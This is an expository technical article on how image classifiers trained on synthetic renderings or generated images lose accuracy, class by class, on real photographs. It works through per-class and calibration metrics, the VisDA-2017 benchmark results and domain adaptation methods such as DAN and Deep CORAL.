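# Per-class and average accuracy when image classifiers trained on synthetic images are tested on real photographs

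## The problem and the measures it needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as car, truck or knife. It learns the classes from labelled examples, usually photographs collected and labelled by hand. Software can also make the examples. A graphics program can render a 3D model of a truck from any angle and in any light, and a text-to-image generator can make a picture from the words "a photo of a truck". Both kinds of image are synthetic, and whoever makes them chooses the labels before making them.

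When a classifier trained on synthetic images is tested on real photographs, its accuracy usually falls, by more for some classes than others. It still recognises some classes well but almost never recognises others, and a single accuracy figure does not show which classes these are.

The labelled synthetic training images are the *source*, and the real photographs are the *target*. The difference between them is the *synthetic-to-real shift*. A *source-only model* is trained on the labelled source with no adaptation to the target. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* adds unlabelled real photographs to the training. A *real-trained reference* is a classifier trained on labelled photographs of the same kind as the target. It is included for comparison because some classes are hard to recognise in photographs whatever the training set.

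### Why train on synthetic images

Synthetic images are attractive mainly because of their labels. The rendering software places every object in the scene, so the correct annotation comes "for free", as Kar, Prakash and colleagues put it in *Meta-Sim* (2019). A rendering pipeline can also produce an almost unlimited number of labelled images, which Peng, Usman and colleagues give in *Syn2Real* (2018) as a reason to use one where real labels are expensive and simulation is easy.

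Some subjects are rare, such as scratches and pits, which appear on a small fraction of manufactured parts and take an expert to mark. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann, 2026) describes a scratch detector whose performance collapsed when it was trained on few real images. Adding renderings kept performance high with only 10% of the real images, but training on renderings alone gave clearly worse performance than training on the full real set.

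Other subjects are both rare and private. In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, Feng, Long and colleagues (2026) trained six network designs only on generated faces of children with one of 103 rare genetic conditions, then tested them on real faces. With the 8,000 generated faces that most resembled the real examples, three designs scored higher than the same designs trained on real photographs, and three scored lower. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, reached 13.3% with these generated faces and 9.9% with real photographs. With 10,000 generated faces, five of the six designs scored lower than their counterparts trained on real photographs. "Comparable" is therefore a fair description of the best setting they tried, but the accuracies are low, even though blind guessing would give only about 1%. An average of 13% over 103 conditions could mean a little success on every condition, or good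 recognition of a dozen and none of the rest.

Replacing private photographs with synthetic images does not automatically protect privacy. *SoK* (2025), a survey of synthetic images as substitutes for real ones, describes the usual arrangement, in which a generator learns from the private photographs and its output is shared in their place. *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires* (2026) warns of amplified privacy risks when a training set mixes real and generated images (its experiments use 100 real and 400 generated per class). *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) scores how closely generated lesions resemble patients' images, but cautions that the score does not guarantee privacy. It also found that a single overall quality score did not suit every diagnosis, and it advises anyone adding generated images to a rare class to measure the effect on each class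 separately, using held-out real images.

### What changes between a synthetic image and a photograph

A renderer reproduces only what somebody modelled. The labels are exact, but Sinha and colleagues note that the texture, contrast and sensor characteristics of a particular camera are approximate. Kar and colleagues divide the resulting difference between synthetic and real images into an appearance gap, which lies in the pixels, and a content gap, which lies in what the scenes contain and how they are laid out. Their example of the content gap is Virtual KITTI, a synthetic driving dataset matched to a set of recordings from Karlsruhe. Tokyo has heavier traffic and far more high-rise buildings, and making the images more realistic would not add these to the dataset.

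Image generators have different weaknesses from renderers. They learn texture and lighting from photographs, so their pictures can look more real than renderings, but nobody specified the scene object by object, and the label is accurate only to the extent that the generator followed the prompt. Sinha and colleagues list approximate annotation and hallucinated content as drawbacks. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) lists other possible causes of poor accuracy on real photographs, including distorted texture, structure and fine detail, and a drift away from the real distribution together with a loss of variety. Lost variety can hurt a classifier even when every picture is flawless, because a classifier trained on a thousand good pictures of the same sort of truck learns little about other trucks.

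To explain why particular classes fail, it helps to sort these differences by what they do to a class. Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label. A labelled collection then has a joint distribution

$$p(x,y) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y),$$

where $p(y)$ gives how common each class is and $p(x\mid y)$ gives how the images of a class look.

A change in how a class looks is a change in $p(x\mid y)$. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons, where the animals and their labels are unchanged. The change can be larger for some classes than for others, which is one reason transfer is uneven.

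A change in how common the classes are is a change in $p(y)$. Whoever builds a synthetic set chooses the class sizes, which need not match how common the classes are in the world. Test sets of real photographs also depend on their builders' choices. For the VisDA-2017 benchmark, which they describe under the name Syn2Real, Peng and colleagues kept only 4,000 of the more than 120,000 available photographs in the "person" class.

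The last kind of change concerns what a label covers. Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, point out that semantic categories often have loose definitions, so that one labeller's "grass" is another's "lawn". A "truck" class rendered entirely from lorries may face a target in which "truck" includes pickups. Peng and colleagues built an extreme case on purpose. In one of their tasks a class called "unknown" covers 33 kinds of rendered object in the source and photographs from 69 other categories in the target. Misaligned labels trouble real-to-real comparisons as well. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, suspected them when accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, predicted accuracy on a set of video frames less well than it predicted accuracy elsewhere. (Their "synthetic shift" means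 photographs altered with noise, blur and the like, which is a different thing from synthetic training images.)

The literature has no settled names for these changes, as Lemberger and Panico (2020) complain at the start of *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*. A change in class frequencies is called prior shift, label shift or target shift. A change in how the images look is called conditional shift, or covariate shift by writers who start from $p(x)$ and assume that the same image would get the same label in both domains. A change in what a label covers is usually called concept shift.

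The distinctions matter because the repairs differ so much. If only the frequencies change, the repair is arithmetic. Lemberger and Panico multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its target frequency to its source frequency, then rescale:

$$p_T(k\mid x)=\frac{w_k\,p_S(k\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_S(j\mid x)},\qquad w_k=\frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)}.$$

The target frequencies need not be known, since an iterative procedure can estimate them from unlabelled target images. But the derivation assumes that each class looks the same in source and target, which is not true when the source images are synthetic and the target images are real. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) describes adapting to a change in look as ill-posed in general, because unlabelled target images do not determine what each class looks like in the target without further assumptions.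 *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats concept shift as the hardest case, because the classifier has to learn new boundaries, possibly from new labelled examples.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose there are $K$ classes and $N$ test photographs, of which $n_k$ truly belong to class $k$, and the classifier gets $c_k$ of those right. Accuracy within the true class, or *recall*, is $R_k = c_k/n_k$. From these numbers come the usual summaries:

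$$\text{overall accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,R_k$$

$$\text{mean per-class accuracy}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k,\qquad \text{worst-class accuracy}=\min_k R_k$$

Overall accuracy weights each class by its share of the test images, while mean per-class accuracy weights all classes equally.

An invented example shows how far apart they can lie. A test set holds 700 cars, 200 trucks and 100 knives, and the classifier's answers fall out like this:

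| True class | Assigned to car | Assigned to truck | Assigned to knife | Images | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 665 | 35 | 0 | 700 | 95% |
| Truck | 180 | 20 | 0 | 200 | 10% |
| Knife | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| All images | 855 | 55 | 90 | 1,000 | |

The classifier gets 775 of the 1,000 images right, so its overall accuracy is 77.5%. Its mean per-class accuracy is (95 + 10 + 90)/3 = 65%. Its worst-class accuracy is 10%, for trucks, and a reader couldn't infer this from the overall accuracy alone.

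The table's columns give the *precision* for each class, which is the share of images assigned to the class that belong to it. This equals $c_k/m_k$, where $m_k$ is the number of images the classifier assigned to class $k$. Precision for cars is 665 out of 855, or 78%, well below their recall of 95%, because the classifier labeled most of the trucks it missed as cars. Precision for knives is 100%. A class can have high precision and very low recall if the classifier rarely assigns images to it but is right when it does.

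Measuring recall and precision requires labels. Recall requires the true class of every image, which determines its row in the table, and precision requires knowing which of the images assigned to a class belong to it. Without labels, only the bottom row is left, which gives the number of images assigned to each class (855, 55 and 90). The 55 images in the truck column could mean that the classifier recognizes trucks poorly or that the target set contains few of them.

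Published results can show wider gaps than the invented example. Peng and colleagues tested a version of the "unknown" task in which unknown objects outnumbered the twelve named classes ten to one, and report that a source-only model reached 86% overall accuracy. It got 93% of the unknowns right but averaged only 26% on the named classes, so its mean per-class accuracy was 31%. A model adapted with unlabelled photographs had an overall accuracy of 53% and a mean per-class accuracy of 65%. The source-only model was 33 points ahead on overall accuracy but 34 points behind on mean per-class accuracy.

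It would be easy to conclude that mean per-class accuracy solves the problem. It doesn't, if there are many classes. When one class drops, overall accuracy moves by the share of that class times its drop:

$$\Delta(\text{overall accuracy})=\frac{n_k}{N}\,\Delta R_k$$

If a test set has 1,000 classes of equal size, each class contributes a tenth of a percentage point to overall accuracy. If accuracy on ten of them falls from 100% to 0%, overall accuracy therefore falls by one point. Mean per-class accuracy falls by the same amount, because the two measures are equal when the classes are the same size.

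Worst-class accuracy is useful because it falls to zero if the classifier gets every image of any one class wrong. But it is the minimum of many noisy estimates, so it can be low by chance. If each of 1,000 classes had a true accuracy of exactly 80% and the test set held 50 images of each, the worst class would typically score around 60%. A low minimum on a small test set is therefore a reason to retest that class with more images.

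### Confidence and calibration

A neural-network classifier outputs a probability for every class, with the probabilities summing to one, and picks the most probable class. The probability of that class is its *confidence*. If confidence were reliable, it might show where a classifier is failing before anyone labels the photographs.

Reliable here means *calibrated*: confidence agrees with the share of predictions that are correct. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, in the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), 80 should be right. With $\hat Y$ for the predicted class and $\hat P$ for the confidence, perfect calibration is

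$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y\mid \hat P = p)=p\quad\text{for all } p\in[0,1].$$

No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$, so the usual measure works with groups. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and adds the gaps up, each weighted by the bin's share of the images:

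$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their time had become less well calibrated as they became more accurate, and that temperature scaling, a correction with a single adjustable number, often restored calibration. One known weakness of ECE is that it depends on the number of bins. Pavlovic (2025) explains in *Understanding Model Calibration* that using few bins biases ECE, while using many leaves some nearly empty and makes it unstable. Another weakness is that ECE pools all the classes.

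Pooling matters most here because it can hide large calibration errors within classes. In the invented example, suppose mean confidence is 85% on photographs of cars, 60% on trucks and 60% on knives. The average over all 1,000 images is 0.7 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 60 = 77.5%, which equals overall accuracy, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on average. Yet its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 50 points on trucks and falls short by 10 points on cars and 30 on knives. These errors cancel when each class is weighted by its share of the images.

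That only compares averages, so the binned ECE could still be above zero. If every car gets a confidence of 85% and everything else gets 60%, the upper bin holds 700 images with a gap of 10 points, and the lower bin holds 300 with a gap of 23.3 (110 of the 300 are right, or 36.7%). ECE is then 14%, which is large enough to notice. But with the same class averages, ECE can also be zero. This happens if 630 cars, 80 trucks and 40 knives get a confidence of 90%, with 675 of those 750 predictions right, and the other 250 images get 40%, with 100 right. Each bin's accuracy then equals its confidence, every class has the same accuracy and mean confidence as before, and trucks are still 50 points overconfident.

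*Class-wise calibration* checks each class separately. In its formal version the check concerns the probability $\hat p_k$ that the classifier gives to class $k$, whether or not $k$ is the class it picks. Among all images that get a probability $q$ of being a truck, a share $q$ should be trucks:

$$\mathbb{P}(Y=k\mid \hat p_k(X)=q)=q\quad\text{for every class } k \text{ and every } q.$$

The matching error, which *Full-ECE* (2024) writes out in binned form, is

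$$\text{class-wise ECE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{N}\,\bigl|A_{m,k}-C_{m,k}\bigr|,$$

where $B_{m,k}$ is the set of images whose probability for class $k$ falls in bin $m$, $A_{m,k}$ is the share of them that truly belong to $k$, and $C_{m,k}$ is their average probability for $k$. This is again a mean over classes, so one bad class among many gets diluted here too. The calibration survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) also defines a maximum version, the largest gap in any bin of any class.

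The 50-point truck gap compares mean confidence with accuracy on the photographs that truly show trucks, which the formal check does not do. Pavlovic describes a test set of seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and a classifier that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is zero. If it also always gives 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to toad, its class-wise ECE is zero too, since *Classifier Calibration* notes that always outputting the class proportions is enough to achieve this. Yet it recognises no dog and no toad, and is 70 points overconfident on both. Comparing confidence with accuracy within each true class is therefore a more direct way to find classes that a classifier fails to recognise, and it is needed alongside the formal measures.

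All of these measures need true labels, as Pavlovic points out, and people who train on synthetic images often lack labelled photographs. They can still compute the average confidence for each *predicted* class. This average estimates the precision for that class, but the estimate is good only if confidence is calibrated among those predictions. It does not estimate recall. In the invented example, the average for trucks would cover the 55 images assigned to truck, 35 of which are cars. It would leave out the 180 missed trucks, which are among the 855 images assigned to car and are therefore included in the average for cars.

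## Rendered objects: the 2017 benchmark and its class-by-class results

Researchers were training recognition software on 3D models before 2017. *Learning Deep Object Detectors from 3D Models* (2014) describes a method for objects with few or no labelled photographs. Crowdsourced 3D models of each object are rendered as images, which are used to train a detector, a program that finds an object in an image and names it. It was unclear how closely the renderings had to imitate an object's real appearance. An earlier study had used HOG features, a hand-designed description of the edges in an image, and found that plain grey objects on a white background worked as well as textured objects in natural scenes. The 2014 experiments tried several combinations of colour and texture for object and background. For realistic textures, the researchers stretched five to eight real images per category over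 the models.

### The construction of VisDA-2017

*VisDA* (Peng, Usman and colleagues, 2017) presented a benchmark of more than 280,000 images, the largest of its kind at the time, for a public competition in unsupervised domain adaptation. Later papers call its classification part VisDA-C or Syn2Real-C. This part has 12 classes, and each image has exactly one label.

The source consists of 152,397 renderings of 1,907 3D models from four collections. The team rendered each model from 20 camera angles under four directions of light, or about 80 images per model. They also rendered textured models in plain grey. Their software stood each object on a floor plane and placed the camera so that the object fitted into the frame with a margin. The images therefore show whole objects at much the same size, with nothing in front of them and no real scene behind them. The images are also very bright.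 Tang and Jia (2023), in *A New Benchmark*, put their average pixel value at about 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the averages for ImageNet are between 0.41 and 0.49, depending on the colour channel.

The validation set holds 55,388 objects cropped from COCO, a Microsoft collection of photographs of everyday scenes in which a box marks each object. Each crop includes a margin around the box, and crops less than 70 pixels high or wide were dropped. The test set holds 72,372 crops from YouTube video frames, which have a much lower resolution than the COCO photographs. Competitors could use the COCO labels to tune their methods but had to adapt to the YouTube frames without labels.

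### Results by class

The simplest classifier in the paper is AlexNet, a 2012 network design that was already old when the competition opened. That same year, the winning team passed 90% on the YouTube frames by adapting a newer network. The AlexNet results are therefore dated, but they show how the shift affects each class before any adaptation. The table gives AlexNet's accuracy in per cent when trained on the renderings (source-only) and when trained on photographs from the same target (the real-trained reference).

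| Class | 3D models | COCO, source-only | COCO, real-trained | YouTube, source-only | YouTube, real-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 200 | 64.4 | 87.0 | 47.8 | 94.6 |
| Aeroplane | 179 | 53.5 | 94.9 | 46.5 | 94.5 |
| Car | 160 | 52.2 | 86.5 | 82.7 | 95.5 |
| Bus | 208 | 50.1 | 83.1 | 59.2 | 90.1 |
| Horse | 119 | 27.9 | 93.9 | 21.0 | 93.2 |
| Motorcycle | 217 | 27.6 | 90.9 | 23.2 | 90.4 |
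| Plant | 135 | 25.8 | 94.9 | 46.1 | 95.7 |
| Knife | 178 | 14.9 | 91.8 | 14.4 | 95.1 |
| Skateboard | 146 | 10.5 | 88.9 | 17.2 | 89.5 |
| Truck | 120 | 3.9 | 65.4 | 9.8 | 91.8 |
| Bicycle | 93 | 3.7 | 83.2 | 0.8 | 84.4 |
| Person | 152 | 2.9 | 86.6 | 1.0 | 90.1 |
| Mean | 159 | 28.1 | 87.3 | 30.8 | 92.1 |

Even the "source-only" model had learned from photographs, because all of these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, with only the last layer starting from random values. Its visual features came from real images, and the renderings were its labelled examples of the 12 classes.

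On COCO, the source-only model recognises almost two thirds of the trains and hardly any trucks, bicycles or people. Blind guessing among 12 classes would get 8.3% of each class right. These three classes fall below that, so the network must be assigning them to other classes fairly consistently. Every class has more than 2,000 COCO photographs, so the luck of which photographs went into the test set accounts for about a point at most. (Repeated training runs might vary by more.)

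When the same network design was trained on 70% of the renderings and tested on the other 30%, it classified 99.9% of the test images correctly. This probably overstates its accuracy on renderings of new objects. The sizes of the two sets match a 70/30 split almost to the image, which suggests that the team divided the images and not the 3D models. If so, the network was tested on new views of objects it had been trained on.

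Trucks are somewhat hard to classify on COCO even without the domain shift, since the reference model trained on real images misclassifies a third of them. But the source-only model misclassifies 96%, so the shift causes most of its errors. Person and bicycle are not especially hard, with reference accuracies of 87% and 83%, yet the source-only model's accuracy on both is close to zero. Accuracy on the train class falls by only 23 points.

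Some of this could be due to AlexNet, since a much deeper network did better on some classes. In a 2018 paper, Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-152 without adaptation for a task with an added "unknown" class. With equal numbers of known and unknown objects in the target, it recognised 69% of motorcycles, 66% of horses and 27% of bicycles on COCO, all far above AlexNet. People stayed at 1%, trucks stayed at 0%, and knives fell to 0%. The comparison is loose because the renderings were different and the network could also answer "unknown", as it may have done for the knives.

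### The same renderings against two targets

The source-only model's mean accuracy is similar on COCO (28.1%) and YouTube (30.8%), but its accuracy on some classes differs much more. Car rises from 52% on COCO to 83% on YouTube, and plant from 26% to 46%, while train falls from 64% to 48%. The training images are identical, so these differences must come from the photographs.

Cars may be easier to recognise on YouTube, where the real-trained reference for car is 9 points higher, and this might account for part of the source-only model's 30-point rise. The reference for plant is almost the same on both targets, so general difficulty does not explain the 20-point difference for that class. Nor does it explain the result for train, where the reference rises by 8 points but the source-only model falls by 17.

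The accuracy of a class therefore depends on the target as well as the source. The order of the classes is still similar on both targets, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order), and truck, bicycle and person are the bottom three on both. Testing on COCO alone would have identified the least accurate classes on YouTube, but would have given badly wrong estimates of the accuracy for cars and trains.

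Which target is harder depends on the network. AlexNet's mean accuracy is higher on YouTube than on COCO, but ResNeXt-152, a newer network that Peng and colleagues trained on the same renderings, scored 41.2% on COCO and 38.6% on YouTube.

### Labels, definitions and similar classes

Some of the errors on photographs come from the labels. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen, in *Adaptiope*, found that many of the benchmark's images labelled "car" show trucks or an unrecognisable blur. Others show a motorcycle or a horse in front of a car, and although all three are classes in the benchmark, only one label counts as correct. *Contradistinguisher* (2020) reports that in most of the misclassified cases observed, the predicted label looked right because the image did contain the predicted object. Those examples came from an adapted model, and they don't show what share of source-only errors have this cause.

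Ringwald and Stiefelhagen measured the effect of bad labels directly in another benchmark, Office-31, which covers 31 kinds of office object. After they replaced 834 of its 2,817 product photographs, a source-only model trained on webcam photographs scored 74.1% on the product photographs, up from 63.9%. An adapted model's accuracy on desktop computers rose from 37% to 94%, because many of the old pictures of computers also showed a monitor. Wrong labels did far less harm in the training images than in the test images. When the product photographs served as the source, cleaning them hardly changed accuracy and sometimes lowered it slightly.

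The evidence for VisDA-2017 is only indirect. When trained and tested on the same domain, ResNet-101 reached 99.9% on the renderings but 95.8% on the photographs. The paper that reports these results attributes the difference to the labels and the image quality. That is plausible, but 80 tidy views of each 3D model are also easier to fit than street scenes.

Bad labels cannot be the main reason the network trained on renderings classifies only 3% of people correctly, because the reference network trained on real photographs learned from the same imperfect labels and got 87% right. When a crop shows a person on a bicycle, a network trained on COCO can learn which of the two is usually labeled, for instance from how the object fills the crop. A network trained on renderings of single objects cannot learn this, though nobody seems to have measured the reference network's advantage from it.

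A class can also be defined differently in the source and target images. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen point out that the rendered "knife" class includes cleavers and axes, while the photographs show mostly kitchen knives. This may be one reason knives score only 15%, but testing this would require removing the axes and retraining.

Similarity between classes may also explain some of the errors. *Self-Supervised Noisy Label Learning for Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) identifies bus, car, train and truck as easy to confuse. For the source-only AlexNet, three of these are among the four best classes on COCO and truck is among the worst, as expected if the network labels trucks as one of the other three. On YouTube, 83% of cars and 10% of trucks are classified correctly, and a tendency to label vehicles as cars may explain both figures. But the table gives only recall, so confirming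 this would require counts of the classes assigned to the misclassified trucks. Similarity between vehicles also cannot explain the failure on people, knives and skateboards.

### Number of models, class sizes and cropping

Bicycle, one of the worst classes, has the fewest 3D models (93), and truck has the third fewest. Across all 12 classes, the rank correlation between the number of models and source-only accuracy is about 0.6 on either target, which is only just distinguishable from chance with so few classes. But knife and aeroplane have almost the same number of models (178 and 179) and score 15% and 54% on COCO, while motorcycle has the most models and scores only 28%.

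Each model contributed about 80 images, so classes with more models also had more images, and the table cannot be used to separate their effects. The number of images alone seems unimportant, at least after adaptation. Peng and colleagues cut the source to 480 renderings, or 40 per class on average, before the mean accuracy of an adapted model began to fall. Variety within a class may matter more than either count, though this is conjecture. If all 152 models of people stood upright with their arms at their sides, the network would have learned little about people who sit, ride or bend over.

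Class frequencies explain very little. Trucks make up 6.3% of the renderings and 10.0% of the COCO crops, so the reweighting formula from the previous section would multiply the probability of "truck" by 1.6. But it would multiply the probability of "car" by 2.2, so "truck" would become less likely relative to "car".

The renderings always show the whole object, whereas photographs may show half a bus behind a tree. Small and awkwardly shaped crops lower accuracy. Peng and colleagues restored the crops they had excluded for being under 70 pixels high or wide, which added 35,591 images to COCO and 4,533 to YouTube. Mean accuracy for ResNeXt-152 fell from 41.2% to 26.3% on COCO and from 38.6% to 37.0% on YouTube. These drops cannot explain why classifiers fail on trucks in the standard benchmark, because it excludes such crops and the figures are means across classes.

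*Orient Anything* (2024) trains networks on renderings for a related task, estimating which way an object faces. It found that randomly cropping the renderings to imitate partly hidden objects significantly improved results on real images. It is unknown whether cropping would also improve classification of VisDA's people and bicycles.

### Texture, background and controlled renderings

Peng and colleagues tested only one explanation by class, missing context. They trained on renderings of the 12 classes cropped from crowded synthetic scenes, so that each object had some clutter behind it. They expected this to make the training images more like the photographs, but accuracy dropped by 3–5% for most classes and by 10–20% for knife, skateboard and truck. Their explanation is that the synthetic clutter was random, so it lacked the information about the object that real backgrounds provide (sheep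 stand on grass). The experiment appears in their analysis of an adapted model, and crops from crowded scenes may differ from the original renderings in more than the background.

Tang and Jia had more control over the rendering. They used ten of the 12 classes, leaving out horse and person. For each image they randomly chose a 3D model, its surface texture, the camera's distance and position, the lighting, and a background picture. They trained networks from scratch, without ImageNet pretraining, in two ways. One network was trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 12,000 renderings per class, and the other on 64 new renderings at each of 200,000 steps, for a total of 12.8 million with no repeats.

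They tested the networks on the COCO photographs of the ten classes. The table gives overall accuracy and then mean per-class accuracy, in per cent, for ResNet-50. "Weak" augmentation means random cropping and flipping of the training images, and "strong" augmentation adds changes of size and colour. (Their name for the second measure is "mean class precision", but on class-balanced test sets they give one figure for both measures, which makes sense only if it is an average of recall.)

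| Training images | No augmentation | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA-2017 renderings | 22.0 / 14.7 | 26.0 / 16.8 | 33.1 / 27.5 |
| New renderings, fixed set | 23.4 / 23.4 | 24.0 / 22.9 | 42.2 / 41.7 |
| New renderings, always fresh | 25.0 / 26.1 | 27.5 / 27.5 | 42.8 / 42.3 |

Without augmentation, training on the new fixed set instead of the VisDA-2017 renderings raises overall accuracy by only one point but mean per-class accuracy by almost nine. With the more varied renderings, correct classifications are spread more evenly across the classes. It is not clear from the averages which classes improved.

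More images from the same renderer evidently do not close the gap between renderings and photographs. Without augmentation, replacing a fixed training set with an endless supply of fresh images raised accuracy from 88% to 98% on new renderings of the same kind, but only from 23% to 25% on photographs. With strong augmentation, which takes little extra effort, the fixed set reached 42% on photographs, and fresh images added less than a percentage point. The other two network designs in the study, ViT-B and Mixer-B, gained nothing from fresh images under strong augmentation. When Tang and Jia repeatedly doubled the size of a fixed set, accuracy on photographs almost stopped rising well before the largest set.

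Another of their results suggests that "synthetic" is too broad a category, since a network trained on one set of renderings can be nearly useless on another. ResNet-50 trained on the VisDA-2017 renderings without augmentation scored 11% on Tang and Jia's renderings, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

Tang and Jia then held one rendering factor constant at a time during training and let it vary in the test. With every factor random, accuracy was 87.6%. Fixing the camera position lowered it to between 25% and 34%, depending on the position, and training without backgrounds lowered it to about 18%. Accuracy was between 50% and 80% with a single surface texture, and between 69% and 81% with a fixed camera distance. Restricting the light made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed at 86% or more.

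The VisDA-2017 renderings vary in viewpoint, which matters a great deal according to this list, and in light, which hardly matters, but the objects have no real backgrounds and are all about the same size. The list comes from an experiment that tested networks only on renderings and averaged the results over ten classes. The experiment shows which kinds of variety a network needs when the test images contain them, but it does not show whether missing backgrounds cause the failures on trucks in COCO.

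Pre-training had a large effect in Tang and Jia's tests on real photographs. In this series of runs, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the VisDA-2017 renderings reached a mean per-class accuracy of 14.2%. Starting from the standard ImageNet weights raised this to 51.8%, and long pre-training on Tang and Jia's own 12.8 million renderings, with no labelled photographs, raised it to 53.7%. Variety that seems useless in brief training may therefore help in much longer training.

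### Later rendered sets

The problem persists in newer benchmarks with cleaner labels or better renderings. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen's Adaptiope has 123 classes, with 100 images per class in each of three domains: renderings, product photographs, and photographs from customer reviews. They checked the labels by hand and used more detailed 3D models than VisDA's, rendered at higher resolution, though without textures and with only five models per class. A source-only ResNet-50 trained on the renderings scored 2.0% on the customer photographs, where guessing would give 0.8%, and the newer ResNeXt-50 scored 4.7%. Label errors cannot explain such low scores because the labels are clean, but the number of classes, the fine distinctions between them (bicycle helmet and motorcycle helmet, for example), and the small number of 3D models could all contribute.

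Tang and Jia built two larger tasks from renderings with random textures and backgrounds. On 49 classes of photographs from several collections, a source-only ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights had an overall accuracy of 51.9% and a mean per-class accuracy of 42.2%. On 39 classes of photographs chosen for their complicated contexts, the figures were 22.0% and 20.5%. The class lists differ, so this comparison is weaker than the one between COCO and YouTube, but it also suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of photographs when the renderer stays the same.

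Work from 2026 has mostly examined how to vary the renderings. *Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining* (2026) identifies printed parts by comparing them with renderings of their design files. Accuracy rose with the number of renderings, by less each time, and peaked at around 24. It was higher with views from two heights than with the same number from one. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), on detecting industrial parts, cites an earlier result in which doubling the training set from 4,000 to 8,000 renderings raised the detection score from 96.1 to 96.4, and concludes that how the renderings vary matters more than their number. These are aggregate scores on objects whose exact shape is available to the renderer, which is much easier than recognising any truck from 120 models of trucks.

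*MAPS* (2026) provides a tool that could test the explanations class by class. It offers renderable models for 560 ImageNet classes and independent control of nine scene factors, including camera, light and background. It is designed to test existing vision models on renderings, rather than to train models on renderings and test them on photographs. But researchers could also use it to render trucks with and without a road behind them, train a network on each version, and count how many real trucks each network recognises.

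## What adaptation repaired and which classes it left behind

Researchers testing unsupervised domain adaptation on VisDA-2017 normally train on the test photographs themselves, with the labels removed. The best methods published up to 2020 reached a mean per-class accuracy above 80% on the COCO photographs, compared with 28% for the source-only AlexNet and 43% to 56% for newer source-only networks. Some classes that started near zero recovered almost completely. Trucks recovered only partly, and several methods lowered accuracy on cars.

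The photographs used for adaptation have no labels, so each method relies on an assumption instead, for instance that renderings and photographs should produce similar features, or that a confident prediction is probably right. How adaptation affects a class that the network hardly recognises depends largely on that assumption.

### Matching feature statistics

A network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer picks a class from them. If photographs and renderings produced the same spread of features, a classifier that works on the renderings might work on the photographs too. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, built a method called DAN on this idea. It measures how far apart the two sets of features are with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

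$$d^2=\mathbb{E}[k(s,s')]+\mathbb{E}[k(t,t')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,t)]$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the features of two random source images, $t$ and $t'$ are those of two random target images, and $k$ is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. The distance compares the average similarity within each domain with the average similarity between them. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. DAN combines several kernels and adds the distance at each of AlexNet's last three layers to the classification loss on the source labels. It keeps the first three layers fixed at their ImageNet-trained weights because their features are general enough to transfer.

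Deep CORAL, which Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, introduced, compares only the covariances, meaning how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of source and target, and the norm adds up the squared differences between their entries. On its own this loss has a useless solution: the network could map every image to the same point, which makes both matrices zero. Sun and Saenko therefore train with the classification loss alongside it.

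Neither distance takes class into account, because both pool all the photographs. Suppose a network never predicts "truck". Sun and Saenko apply their loss to the last layer, which has one output per class. The truck output varies a lot on the renderings and hardly at all on the photographs, so the loss pushes it to rise on some photographs. These need not be photographs of trucks, because the covariances match just as well if the output rises on vans and buses. MMD has the same limitation, since it would not change if the photographs of trucks swapped places in feature space with an equal number of photographs of buses.

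Class frequencies add another problem. If the features matched perfectly and the classifier made almost no mistakes on renderings, the share of photographs assigned to "car" would equal the share of cars among the renderings, which is 8.4%. But 18.8% of the COCO crops are cars. Whenever a share $q_k$ of the photographs is assigned to class $k$ and a share $\pi_k$ belongs to it, recall obeys

$$R_k\le\frac{q_k}{\pi_k},$$

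so at most 45% of the cars could be right. No real match is perfect, and the limit is therefore only a guide. Still, when Peng and colleagues applied these methods to AlexNet, accuracy on COCO cars fell from 52% to 31% with DAN and to 35% with Deep CORAL. Frequencies can't be the whole explanation, because DAN also lost 14 points on YouTube cars, where the limit would be 83%.

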